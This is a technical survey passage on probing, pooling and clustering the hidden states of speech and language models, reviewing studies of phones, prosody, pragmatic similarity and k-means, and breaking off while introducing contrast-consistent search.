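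The researchers tested six models on two collections of English speech, averaging the frames of each phone. For every phone recording, they ranked all the others by distance and calculated how often one from the same class was closer than one from a different class. Phones scored higher than speakers in every model. Representations that grouped speakers more strongly tended to group phones less strongly. HuBERT and WavLM grouped speakers best in their early layers and phones best in their late ones.

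The argument holds for a single division into groups, but it does not show that both scores must be low. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of one of 40 phone vectors and one of 40 speaker vectors, where the two sets are perpendicular and any two phones are as far apart as any two speakers. Two recordings of the same phone by different speakers are then closer together than two that differ in both phone and speaker. Since most pairs with different phones also have different speakers, the phone score would be about 0.99. The speaker score would be the same, even though no division into 40 groups could match both sets of labels.

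Prominence has a stricter limit because, if phone and speaker vary independently, their shares of the total variance cannot add up to more than 100%. Once they account for most of the variance, one share has to fall as the other rises. The trade-off that Riera and colleagues observed is therefore a fact about these models, not a necessary result of their score. The score is also flawed near chance. It takes the larger of the same-class and other-class results for each recording, so it can never fall below 0.5, even if recordings of the same class are unusually far apart.

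Models with better grouping also tended to perform better in trained systems. Each model's highest phone score across its layers had a correlation of 0.84 with published phone recognition results, and the correlation for speaker identification was 0.75. Both figures are uncertain because so few models were compared.

### Words and spoken sentences

Speech models that hold similar amounts of information about words can differ widely in how well distances between their representations identify those words. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, used canonical correlation analysis, which can give extra weight to useful directions, to relate the hidden states of ten models to the identity of the spoken word. The models had similar scores. The researchers then averaged the frames of each word and used cosine similarity to decide whether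 two recordings contained the same word. The best and worst models had very different scores on this task.

Dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one recording in time so that matching frames line up, narrowed the gap. A small recurrent network trained on the frames narrowed it further, with average precision scores of 0.93 to 0.95 out of 1 for the models tested. The words were therefore recoverable even in models that did poorly when their averaged frames were compared by cosine similarity. Part of the loss came from averaging, because the frames near the middle of a word carried most of the information about which word it was.

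Pasad and colleagues compared the cosine similarity of 638 pairs of spoken sentences with human ratings of how close the sentences were in meaning. The best speech model, a version of HuBERT also trained to match speech with pictures, reached a rank correlation of 0.64. Counting the words that two transcripts shared gave 0.4, and a text model gave 0.77. Four people read every sentence, and the researchers averaged the cosines over all 16 combinations of readers for each pair. This evens out differences between voices, so a search that compares single recordings could do worse.

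### Turning frames into tokens

Many systems that process speech like text begin by turning it into tokens. They run k-means on the hidden states to choose a set of centre points, then replace each frame with the number of its nearest centre. Frames with the same nearest centre receive the same token, even if a probe could tell them apart. A change in pitch therefore alters a frame's token only if it changes which centre is nearest.

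Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, measured how often this happens. They used software to raise the pitch of one word by 15%, about two and a half semitones, without changing anything else in the recording. They then counted the edits needed to turn the word's original tokens into the new ones. For comparison, they also counted the edits between recordings of different people reading the same sentence. The table gives edits as a percentage of the number of tokens for layer 10 of four models, with 100 and 2,000 centres.

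| Model | Pitch of one word raised, 100 / 2,000 centres | Different speakers, 100 / 2,000 centres |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 5.9% / 9.4% | 41.3% / 56.3% |
| ContentVec, a HuBERT variant trained to ignore the speaker | 5.6% / 8.2% | 39.5% / 53.5% |
| data2vec | 5.6% / 8.0% | 26.0% / 39.9% |
| emotion2vec, data2vec trained further on emotional speech | 11.3% / 12.5% | 39.7% / 47.0% |

Most tokens did not change when the pitch rose. Changing the speaker had a much larger effect, but real speakers also differ in pronunciation, timing and intonation, so the figures do not isolate the effect of voice. Using more centres made the tokens more sensitive to both pitch and speaker, because each centre covered a smaller region.

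The speech used to compute the centres also matters. When Onda and colleagues ran k-means on emotional speech instead of neutral reading, HuBERT's pitch figures rose to 7.1% and 11.0%, but its speaker figures rose too, to 47.3% and 61.6%. Smoothing HuBERT's final layer, by averaging each frame with its neighbours over a window of 9 or 11 frames, made the tokens more sensitive to pitch and less sensitive to the speaker when there were 2,000 centres.

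Making a single word louder changed its tokens, but making the whole sentence louder by the same factor had almost no effect in HuBERT, ContentVec or data2vec. These models probably cancel overall loudness when they normalise the audio. Emotion2vec was more sensitive to changes to the whole sentence.

Tokens can also lose information about phones that is present in the hidden states. In data2vec, the match between tokens and phones dropped sharply after layer 10, especially with few cluster centres. Yet earlier studies found that data2vec's hidden states supported better speech recognition than HuBERT's.

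Tokens can change with pitch without encoding it in a usable way, since the replacements could be arbitrary. Onda and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery of prosody from the tokens still needs to be tested. They also left out timing, because many systems merge repeated tokens and so discard the duration of each sound. Studies of human listeners suggest that this could be a serious loss.

### Which "yeah" sounds most like which

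In *Representation of perceived prosodic similarity of conversational feedback*, Qian, Figueroa and Skantze (2025) compared distances with human judgements of prosody. They used short responses such as "yeah", "okay" and "mhm", whose meaning depends heavily on how the speaker says them. Listeners heard three recordings of the same word and chose the two that sounded most alike. The task resembles an ABX test, except that the listeners decide which recordings belong together.

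The FiCa set contained 400 recordings of a single voice actor, and the Fisher set contained 500 recordings from telephone calls, each of a different speaker. Qian and colleagues formed 1,200 random triads from each set, played every triad to three people, and kept only the triads on which all three agreed. This left 486 triads from FiCa and 394 from Fisher.

Guessing alone would have produced unanimous answers on only about 133 triads in each set, so listeners clearly heard something in common. Some of the agreement was probably still due to chance. If, on each triad, listeners either all recognised the same pair or all guessed, they would have agreed by chance on about 90 of the unanimous FiCa triads and 100 of the unanimous Fisher triads. We could then expect a measure to match the listeners on at most about 88% of the unanimous FiCa triads and 83% of the Fisher ones.

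The researchers calculated how often each measure picked the same pair as the listeners. For the speech models, the table gives the range across layers.

| Measure | FiCa, one speaker | Fisher, many speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Average pitch | 46.9% | 48.7% |
| Pitch range | 36.4% | 45.2% |
| Length of the voiced part | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosine between spectrograms | 65.6% | 62.2% |
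| HuBERT | 60.7–72.6% | 44.9–70.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 56.4–73.3% | 38.8–65.5% |
| W2v-BERT | 43.6–76.8% | 36.6–73.4% |
| Whisper's encoder | 51.4–68.1% | 49.8–60.2% |

Ordinary cosine similarity can therefore reflect prosody quite well when the word is the same, and especially when the speaker is too. But the choice of layer matters a lot, and the last layers generally did poorly. Some layers did worse than a spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency over time. The top of each range is slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same triads they scored it on.

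They then trained a linear projection to pull together the two recordings that listeners had matched and push the third away. On held-out triads from FiCa, HuBERT's score rose from 72.6% to 81.2%. That projection kept all 1,024 dimensions, so the improvement came from changing how much each direction contributed. A projection to only 16 dimensions reached 74.9%. On Fisher, wav2vec 2.0 rose from 65.5% to 71.1%, still below the score of W2v-BERT's best layer without a trained projection.

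The projection shows that HuBERT's states contained prosodic information that the ordinary distances between them did not fully reflect. The size of the gain is less certain. Each FiCa recording appeared in between three and four retained triads on average, and Qian and colleagues do not report keeping training and test recordings separate, so the projection could have learned something about individual recordings. Qian and colleagues also tried many layers and sizes, and the highest of many scores tends to overstate performance.

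### Judgements of feeling, tone and intent

Two utterances can serve the same purpose even when they use different words. Ward and Marco (2024), in *A Collection of Pragmatic-Similarity Judgments over Spoken Dialog Utterances*, asked people to rate this likeness, which they call pragmatic similarity. Each pair was an utterance from a real conversation and a re-enactment of it. Some re-enactors copied the original delivery, some saw only the written words, and some expressed the same thing in different words. A speech synthesiser produced other versions. Six to nine judges rated each pair from 1 to 5 for "overall feeling, tone, and intent".

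Ward, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a General-Purpose Model of Perceived Pragmatic Similarity*, tried to predict the judges' average ratings. They averaged the 1,024 features of HuBERT's last layer over each utterance and calculated the cosine between the two resulting vectors. Using the first set of English ratings, they then selected 103 features that made the cosine agree better with the judges. On a second set of English pairs, not used in the selection, the correlation with the judges rose from 0.41 to 0.74.

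| Measure | Same words | Different words | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine over all 1,024 HuBERT features | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Cosine over 103 selected features | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of the written words, from a BERT-based model | – | 0.50 | – |

Selecting features gives the other 921 a weight of zero, much as a probe can ignore irrelevant coordinates. Before selection, the cosine often overestimated similarity when both speakers were children or the recordings had similar background noise. Ward and colleagues did not find these errors among the worst predictions made with the selected features.

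The improvement came entirely from pairs with the same words. When the words differed, selection made the result worse, and comparing the text worked better than either version of the cosine. Most of the pairs used to choose the features had identical words, so information about meaning was of little use in choosing them. The synthesised re-enactments may also have helped. Judges would probably rate these low, so a measure that only detected artificial voices would still agree with them to some extent. Testing without those pairs would show how much they helped.

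The useful features also depended on the language. Repeating the selection with Spanish ratings produced 101 features, but only about two dozen of them were among the 103 chosen for English, compared with about ten expected by chance. On Spanish pairs, the features chosen for English raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.53, while those chosen for Spanish raised it to 0.72.

Ward, Marco and Fuentes (2024), in *Which Prosodic Features Matter Most for Pragmatics?*, found a similar gap using 100 hand-designed measurements of prosody. Euclidean distance, which weights the measurements equally, had a correlation of only 0.33 with judged similarity (with the sign reversed, since larger distances mean less similarity). A model trained on the differences between the same measurements reached 0.70. The model could also use systematic differences between originals and re-enactments, such as the re-enactments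 being louder, so the comparison somewhat overstates what better weighting alone would achieve.

Timing mattered most. Measurements of speaking rate alone gave a correlation of 0.64, while four kinds of pitch measurement together gave 0.16. The length of the voiced part was also the best simple measure in the study by Qian and colleagues. Systems that merge repeated speech tokens therefore discard some of the information that listeners rely on most.

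### What listeners add to class labels

An ABX test based on class labels treats every pair of questions as equally alike, so it cannot measure whether a hesitant question is closer to a confident one or to a hesitant statement. Similarity judgements can measure this, and they don't require a complete list of categories in advance, which would be hard to write for tone of voice. In pilot sessions, Ward and Marco's judges mentioned confidence, politeness, energy, fluency and speaking rate, and they gave these different weights. Agreement between judges also provides a reference point that class labels lack. In the second English session, the average correlation between two judges was 0.72, while the selected HuBERT features had an average correlation of 0.64 with individual judges.

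Listeners may not judge the quality that researchers ask about. Qian and colleagues told listeners to the Fisher recordings to ignore gender and how naturally high or low a voice was. But average pitch and pitch range still predicted these listeners' choices better than they predicted choices about the single actor's recordings. Absolute pitch differs greatly between speakers, so the researchers suspect that some listeners matched voices instead of prosody. If so, a measure that ignored the speaker, as the researchers intended, would score lower for it. The telephone recordings also contained more noise, which alone could explain some of the speech models' lower scores.

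Ward and Marco also told judges to ignore differences between speakers, but this was not always easy. In a pilot session, judges disagreed about whether one speaker sounded dominant because of what that person meant or because they generally spoke that way.

In *Towards Precision Characterization of Communication Disorders Using Models of Perceived Pragmatic Similarity*, Ward, Segura and colleagues (2024) compared each of 31 utterances with ten by other speakers, so no speaker could be matched with themselves. They chose the ten candidates with a slightly modified version of the HuBERT measure, which gave most of them high similarity scores. The measure's correlation with individual judges was only 0.18, and the judges' correlation with one another was only 0.28. A judge's favourite was among the measure's three highest-scoring candidates 43% of the time, compared with 48% for another judge's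 top three and 30% by chance. The earlier correlation of 0.74 therefore depends largely on telling similar pairs from clearly different ones, which is easier than finding the closest match in a large collection.

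## What averaging over tokens hides from a probe

Many of the speech studies above averaged a model's hidden states over a whole recording before training a classifier or measuring a distance. Probes of whole texts need a similar step. A probe with separate weights for every token would need 819,200 weights for a 200-token text in a model whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, and it would not work on a 150-token text.

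Pooling combines token states, or the probe's scores for them, into a single result for the whole text. Mean pooling averages the states of all tokens, so every token counts equally. Last-token pooling keeps only the final state, which in most language models can contain information from all earlier tokens. Max pooling takes the maximum across tokens, either of each coordinate or of the probe's score. In attention pooling, the probe learns how much weight to give each token.

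Mean pooling is popular because it has no weights to train, works for texts of any length and averages out random variation between tokens, but it can also average out the feature the researcher is looking for.

### How a brief signal gets diluted

Suppose a text has n tokens and the feature shifts the hidden state by d along some direction in k of them. Each token's hidden state also varies randomly along that direction, with standard deviation s, independently of the other tokens. One shifted token then has a signal-to-noise ratio of d/s.

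Averaging spreads the k shifts over all n tokens, so the signal becomes kd/n. The random variation partly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of s/√n. The ratio for the average is therefore

(kd/n) / (s/√n) = kd / (s√n),

which is k/√n times the ratio for one shifted token. With 200 tokens, √n is about 14, so averaging helps if more than 14 tokens carry the feature and hurts if fewer do. If all 200 carry it, the ratio is 14 times that of a single token. If only four do, it is 0.28 times.

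Unlike averaging, max pooling lets a few strong shifts stand out but hides a weak shift, because the largest of 200 random values is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the AUROC for two cases, assuming that the variation is Gaussian and that max pooling keeps the highest token score.

| Feature | One shifted token | Mean pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
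| Strong but brief: d = 4s in 4 of 200 tokens | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.998 |
| Weak but constant: d = s in all 200 tokens | 0.76 | above 0.999 | 0.96 |

Sadeghi and Becker compared the three methods on real data. They pooled only over the tokens that carried the feature. For truthfulness, these were the tokens in the answer to a question, and for sentiment, they were the tokens in the whole review. The table gives the AUROC of the last-token probe and the change under each kind of pooling.

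| Feature | Model | Last token | Mean pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.051 |
| | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043 |
| | Qwen | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078 |
| | Gemma | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054 |

Averaging lowered the score for truthfulness in all three models, although the drop in Qwen was not statistically significant. It slightly raised the score for sentiment, but none of those gains were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that sentiment is spread over the whole review, so averaging does not dilute it.

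The losses for truthfulness are small. If the scores are Gaussian, Llama's fall from 0.957 to 0.941 means that averaging reduced the separation between true and false answers by about 9%. The answers are short, which limits the dilution. Attention has also already carried information from the rest of the text into the last token, so it is not an isolated sample like the tokens in the formula.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted the probe's direction to last-token states and then applied it to every token, where the class averages and the variation can differ, so the larger losses under max pooling don't show that it is a poor method. Max pooling can do well when researchers fit a new probe for each method. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained probes to recognise sentences about environmental, social or governance matters in company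 reports and news articles. The table gives the probes' accuracy for social matters.

| Model | Last token | Mean pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 91.3% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4% | 91.2% | 92.1% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 90.3% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 90.5% | 91.7% | 92.0% |

On environmental matters, the three methods were within one percentage point of one another in each of the three smaller models. Averaging over a single sentence causes little dilution, so the choice of pooling should matter less than it does for long documents.

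Dilution is useful for measuring how much of a text concerns a topic, because the signal in the formula's average is proportional to k, the number of tokens that carry the feature. Hazenoot and colleagues tested this with artificial ten-sentence paragraphs containing zero to ten relevant sentences. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the number of relevant sentences was 0.82 to 0.93 with mean pooling, and 0.61 to 0.89 with the pooling method that had classified single sentences best, usually last-token or max.

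Mean pooling also made the probes less sensitive to the wording of the prompt around each sentence. Across seven wordings of the governance prompt, accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points with the last token, depending on the model, and by 0.6 to 2.4 points with mean pooling.

### Tokens that vary together

Tokens from the same text are not independent. They share a topic, an author and a style, and averaging cannot cancel variation that is the same at every token. If the random variation at any two tokens has correlation r, the standard deviation of the average is

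s√((1 + (n − 1)r)/n).

This never falls below s√r, however long the text is. The table shows the effect for 200 tokens, giving each ratio as a multiple of the ratio for one shifted token.

| Correlation r | Ratio if 4 tokens carry the feature | Ratio if all 200 do | Tokens needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 14.1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 8.2 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 3.1 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 142 |

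Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of averaging and makes the loss for a brief feature more severe.

Correlation between tokens does less damage if it fades with distance. If the correlation is r between neighbouring tokens, r² between tokens two apart, and so on, then a long text of n tokens counts as about n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. For r = 0.8, 200 tokens count as about 22, and longer texts still help.

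These figures describe one fixed direction. A trained probe can often choose another in which the shared variation is weaker.

### Averaging the states or averaging the scores

Instead of averaging the hidden states, a researcher could score every token with a linear probe and average the scores. For fixed weights w and a constant b, the two procedures give exactly the same result:

wᵀ(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n + b = [(wᵀh₁ + b) + … + (wᵀhₙ + b)]/n.

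The choice between them matters only because training on single tokens and training on averages can produce different weights.

For example, suppose that anxiety raises two coordinates by 1 at every token of a 200-token text. Apart from this shift, the first coordinate is constant within each text and varies between texts with variance 1, while the second varies independently from token to token with variance 100. A probe trained on single tokens therefore gives the second coordinate only 1% of the weight of the first, and averaging its scores over each text gives an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging the states over each text reduces the second coordinate's variance to 0.5, so a probe trained on the averaged states gives it twice the weight of the first and reaches an AUROC of 0.89.

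Training a probe on single tokens prevents dilution only if each token has its own label. If every token gets the label of its text, most tokens labelled "anxious" look just like calm ones, and the average difference between the two groups is again kd/n.

The equality also fails if a non-linear step, such as max pooling, comes before the average. Converting each token's score into a probability is another such step, and it limits how much a single token can contribute.

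### Order and combinations

The average of the hidden states is the same whatever order they come in, so no probe trained on it, however flexible, can recover that order or tell whether a feature appeared at the start or the end. The loss is most obvious for features like intonation, where a rise and a fall can have the same average pitch.

A transformer can preserve some of this information, because each hidden state depends on the token's position and context. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" therefore produce different states, not just the same states in a different order. If the states themselves encode who bites whom, a probe on their average may still find it, because averaging loses only the information carried by their order.

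Averaging also hides which features occur together at the same token. Suppose one coordinate is 1 at tokens about the customer and another is 1 at tokens expressing fear. In one text, the customer is afraid, and the four tokens have the states (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). In the other, someone else is afraid, and the states are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (½, ½) for both texts.

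A covariance probe can tell the two texts apart because it multiplies features at each token before averaging. It learns two sets of k directions, where k is now a number the researcher chooses. At each token, it measures the hidden state along all these directions and multiplies every measurement from one set by every measurement from the other. It then averages the products over the text, which still discards the order of the tokens, and passes the resulting k × k table to a linear classifier. In the example, the product of the two coordinates averages ½ in the text about the frightened customer and 0 in the other.

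In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used covariance probes with k = 64 to predict whether language models' forecasts of news events would prove correct. The probes read the hidden states for the question, the accompanying news articles and the model's written reasoning. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.768 for a mean-pooled probe, so most of the usable information was already in the average.

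On Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting, a covariance probe scored 0.756 and an attention probe 0.747. Sarfati and colleagues chose this covariance probe from 756 combinations of layer, position and pooling method using scores on the same test questions, so its figure is probably slightly too high. The probes differed more clearly in calibration, meaning how closely the predicted probabilities matched the actual success rates. Covariance probes were much better calibrated than attention probes, which tended to be overconfident.

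### How an attention probe works

An attention probe is designed to avoid dilution by giving more weight to the tokens that matter. It has two trained parts, a query vector q and a linear classifier.

1. Multiply each hidden state by the query to get a relevance score, qᵀh.
2. Raise *e* to the power of each score and divide by the total over the text. The results are positive weights that add up to 1. This step is called softmax.
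3. Multiply each hidden state by its weight and add up the results to get one vector.
4. Apply the linear classifier to that vector.
5. Compare the prediction with the label, and adjust the query and the classifier together.

If the query vector is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is mean pooling. If the query vector has a very large norm, almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest score.

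Suppose a customer's mood shows only in four tokens of a closing question, and the query can recognise those tokens whatever the mood. If it scores them 5 points higher than the other 196 tokens, the four tokens receive 75% of the total weight. If the variation is independent across tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio is then 2.0 times that of a single token, compared with 0.28 for mean pooling. This is almost the best possible, since averaging only those four tokens would give √4 = 2.

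An attention probe can also detect some combinations. In the frightened-customer example, a query that picks out tokens about the customer would give a high average for fear in one text and a low average in the other.

A learned query can also focus too narrowly. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) probed small language models for the theme, topic, style and narrative features of children's stories that averaged about 225 words. Softmax pooling often concentrated on a single token. Mean pooling also did poorly, probably because it could not filter out uninformative tokens.

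The method that worked best by far gave each token a weight proportional to aᵀp, where a is its hidden state and p is a learned vector. These weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. Since each state is multiplied by a weight that depends on the same state, the pooled vector is

(1/n) Σ (aᵀp)a = [(1/n) Σ aaᵀ]p.

The matrix in brackets contains the average product of each pair of coordinates, so this method is a restricted form of covariance probe. It may therefore succeed partly because it uses combinations of features, and not only because it ignores unimportant tokens. Finke and colleagues rank the three methods but do not give their scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

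### What averaging does to distances

Each hidden state has a part that stays constant throughout the text, such as the influence of its topic or speaker, and a part that changes from token to token. If the changing part is independent across tokens, averaging over n tokens divides its variance by n and leaves the variance of the constant part unchanged. If the constant part accounts for 10% of the variance of single tokens, it accounts for 96% of the variance of 200-token averages. Averaging can therefore make prominent a feature that has little influence on the distances between individual tokens.

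Averaging over tokens makes brief features less prominent. If a feature causes a shift in only four of 200 tokens, the shift in the average is a fiftieth as large. Variance depends on the square of that size, so the feature contributes only 1/2,500 as much variance to the averages as it would to single tokens that carried it. The variance of the part that changes from token to token falls only to 1/200. A constant feature such as topic keeps all of its variance, so the brief feature's variance relative to topic falls by a factor of 2,500. Averaging does not change the balance between two constant features, so an anxious tone that lasts for a whole conversation can still affect distances much less than topic does.

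Comparing two texts token by token shows the same loss. The dot product of two averages equals the average dot product over all pairs of tokens, one from each text. Two 200-token texts form 40,000 pairs, but if four tokens in each text express anxiety, only 16 pairs contain two such tokens. Cosine similarity then divides by the lengths of the two average vectors, which does not restore the influence of those 16 pairs.

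In speech, averaging makes features of the speaker easier for a probe to detect and individual sounds harder. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, argue that averaging over a recording should cancel local phonetic detail and strengthen information about the whole utterance. They trained probes for characteristics such as gender, age and dialect, and found that averaging 50 frames, or one second of audio, worked much better than using a single frame.

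Text length also affects distances. In the example where the constant part accounts for 10% of the variance, the changing part contributes 20 times as much to the squared distance between two 10-token averages as it does between two 200-token averages. Short texts on the same topic therefore lie farther apart than long ones, so a similarity threshold chosen for documents may miss matches between short messages.

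### When a probe on the average fails

A low score for a mean-pooled probe does not show that the feature is absent from the hidden states. Suppose the feature shifts only one token in 200, by two standard deviations. A probe on that token alone would have an AUROC of 0.92, but a probe on the average would have an AUROC of 0.54. With 100 test texts in each class, the standard error at chance would be about 0.04, so a researcher could easily mistake 0.54 for chance. A probe on the tokens where the feature should appear could reveal it, as could an attention probe with enough training data.

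Averaging also complicates comparisons between layers, because a network can move information between tokens as well as lose it. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) synthesised speech in which the emotion in the voice could conflict with the words, such as praise in an angry tone. They trained mean-pooled probes at several depths of three language models that accept audio. The probes' accuracy at identifying the emotion in the voice fell from about 75% at the audio encoder to 67% at the last layer of two models and 59% in the third, Qwen2-Audio. Their accuracy at identifying the sentiment of the words rose above 85%.

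The later layers may discard the tone of voice, or they may keep it in a few positions or in a pattern over time. A probe trained on the average over tokens cannot distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues then trained the models further to report both the vocal emotion and the sentiment of the words. At one late layer of Qwen2-Audio, this raised the probe's accuracy for vocal emotion by 17.4 percentage points. The average can therefore carry much more information about tone than it did in the original models, but this result does not show which explanation accounts for their low score.

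### When a probe on the average succeeds

Mean pooling preserves the overall vocabulary of a text, which can be enough to predict many labels. In the study by Hazenoot and colleagues, a classifier using only word and word-pair frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.954 for environmental sentences, compared with 0.985 for the best probe. So most of the probe's success could have come from wording alone. Finke and colleagues found that probes on networks with random weights kept about 40% of the accuracy of probes on the trained network.

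The concern is greatest when the text names the feature. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested whether probes could detect a concept that language models had been told not to mention. The average AUROC was 0.86 in the main analysis, 0.880 with pooling over only the tokens associated with the concept, and highest, at 0.919, with mean pooling. But many of the prompts contained the forbidden word, so mean pooling included its hidden state in the average.

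Wording may also play a role, because with mean pooling, the difference between prompts that forbade a concept and prompts that did not involve it was largest at layer 1, where the hidden states are still close to the input words. Probe scores also rose when the prompts described the concept without naming it, so the name alone does not explain the result, but a description still contains related words. The study shows that the concept can be decoded from the states for the prompt, which is less surprising than finding it in the states for a reply that avoids it.

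A probe can also predict a label from the difficulty of a question. A probe applied before Eternis-Forecaster 8B began its reasoning could predict whether the forecast would be correct. Its AUROC was about 0.76, which matched the best probe applied to the reasoning. Before the reasoning begins, all attempts at the same question have identical hidden states, so the probe can only separate easy questions from hard ones. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same question would show whether a later probe detects anything beyond difficulty.

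Another problem is that GLM-4.7-Flash often wrote a draft answer in its reasoning, where the probe could detect it. On the full test set, the mean-pooled probe's AUROC was 0.099 higher than that of the model's stated confidence. On the 423 attempts with a usable confidence statement and no draft answer, the advantage fell to 0.055, and its 95% confidence interval included zero.

The average can also reveal a text's length. If every text begins with the same marker token, that token's hidden state contributes 1/n of the average for a text of n tokens, so a linear probe can estimate n from the size of that contribution. A probe for truthfulness could then score well just because the false answers in a dataset were longer than the true ones. Matching the lengths of the two classes removes this shortcut.

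In speech, the shortcut may be the speaker's identity. Herron and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes for age and dialect learned which training speakers belonged to each group and did much worse on new speakers. To prevent this, they first trained a projection of the averaged states onto five dimensions to make speakers harder to identify while keeping the group labels predictable. They then tested the probes on new speakers.

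## What clustering and other label-free searches find

Training a probe requires labelled examples. Researchers who have no labels, or who don't want to decide in advance what to look for, often group similar hidden states and inspect the groups. They can also search for a direction with some expected property, such as opposite values for a statement and its negation. Both methods tend to find prominent features and can miss others that a probe would decode easily.

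### How k-means chooses its groups

The most common clustering method, k-means, divides the hidden states into k groups, where the researcher chooses k. It tries to minimise

J = the sum of ‖h − c‖² over all states,

where h is a hidden state and c is the average of its group. The algorithm starts from k centres, often random ones. It assigns every state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Speech systems use the same procedure to turn audio frames into tokens.

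The total squared distance of the states from their overall average is the same for every grouping. It equals J plus a part that comes from differences between the group averages, so reducing J increases that part. If two groups contain shares p and 1 − p of the states and their averages are |D| apart, this part is p(1 − p)|D|² per state, which is also what a two-class feature contributes to the total variance. With k = 2, k-means therefore searches for the two-way labelling that contributes most to the total variance.

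Ding and He (2004) proved in *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* that k-means is closely related to PCA. For two groups, give each state h a number q that is positive in one group and negative in the other, scaled so that the numbers sum to 0 and their squares sum to 1. Once the overall average is subtracted from every state, the part of the squared distance that lies between the groups is ‖Σqh‖². A division into two groups allows q only two values, but if q could take any values that meet the two conditions, ‖Σqh‖² would be largest when q is proportional to each state's position along the first principal component. The two groups are therefore a two-valued approximation to those positions. With k groups, the first k − 1 components play the same role.

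### Two equally decodable features

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first depends on whether a sentence is about loans or credit cards, and the averages for the two topics are 10 apart, with a standard deviation of 2.5 within each topic. The second depends on whether the sentence is anxious or calm, and the averages for the two moods are 1 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each mood. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe for each feature has 97.7% accuracy.

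| Grouping | Mean squared distance to the group average |
|---|---|
| One group | 31.6 |
| Two groups, divided by mood | 31.3 |
| Two groups, divided by topic | 6.1 |

With k = 2, k-means divides the sentences by topic. Its groups match the topic for 97.7% of sentences and the mood for 50%, which is chance.

Increasing the number of groups does not quickly lead k-means to split the data by mood. With 16 groups, cutting each topic into eight slices leaves a mean squared distance to the group centers of about 0.5, while cutting each topic into four slices and dividing every slice by mood leaves about 0.8. K-means minimizes this distance, so it would still not split by mood. If we multiply the mood coordinate by 100, k-means with two groups splits the data by mood instead of topic, but neither probe's accuracy changes.

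### Looking for dense regions

Density-based methods find crowded regions separated by emptier space. They don't need the number of groups in advance, and the groups can have any shape. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, applied one to networks that process images. The method estimates the density around each image's hidden state from the distances to its nearest neighbours and finds the peaks. A peak counts only if it rises above the dip separating it from the next one by more than the likely error of the estimate.

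Doimo compared the resulting clusters with linear probes, using 90,000 photographs from 300 classes. In the image classifier ResNet152, probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth. The clusters had essentially no agreement with the 300 classes until about layer 142, where one large cluster contained mostly animals and another mostly artefacts. Agreement, measured by the adjusted Rand index, then rose from 0 to 0.55 by layer 153. Probes that separated animals from objects had already stopped improving around layer 124. Doimo points out that a probe can use labels to divide a region of uniform density, whereas a density method needs a sparse region between the groups.

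The table compares four other networks. The accuracy column covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other columns cover the 300 sampled classes.

| Network and layer | Classification accuracy | Share of 30 nearest neighbours in the same class | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, output | 56.5% | 37% | 0.05 |
| VGG19, output | 74.2% | 80% | 0.33 |
| Vision Transformer, last layer | 85% | 75% | 0.55 |
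| iGPT, around layer 20 | – | 35% | about 0 |

AlexNet classifies more than half of the photographs correctly, but its clusters barely match the classes. In the middle layers of iGPT, which learned to generate images without labels, about a third of an image's nearest neighbours share its class, compared with 0.3% by chance. Yet iGPT's clusters don't match the classes at all. Nearest neighbours can therefore reflect a feature that clustering misses.

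The index can also be low when the clusters do reflect something about the pictures. Most of iGPT's medium-sized clusters contained almost only animals or almost only objects. The Vision Transformer's states formed about 605 clusters, twice the number of classes, and splitting a class among several clusters lowers the index even if each cluster contains only one class.

### Searching for truth without labels

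Some researchers want to know whether a language model represents a statement as true, even when its output suggests otherwise. People may not know the right answers to use as labels, and a probe trained on human labels might learn what people believe instead. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels.

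1. Turn each question into two statements with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the hidden state of the last token of each statement.
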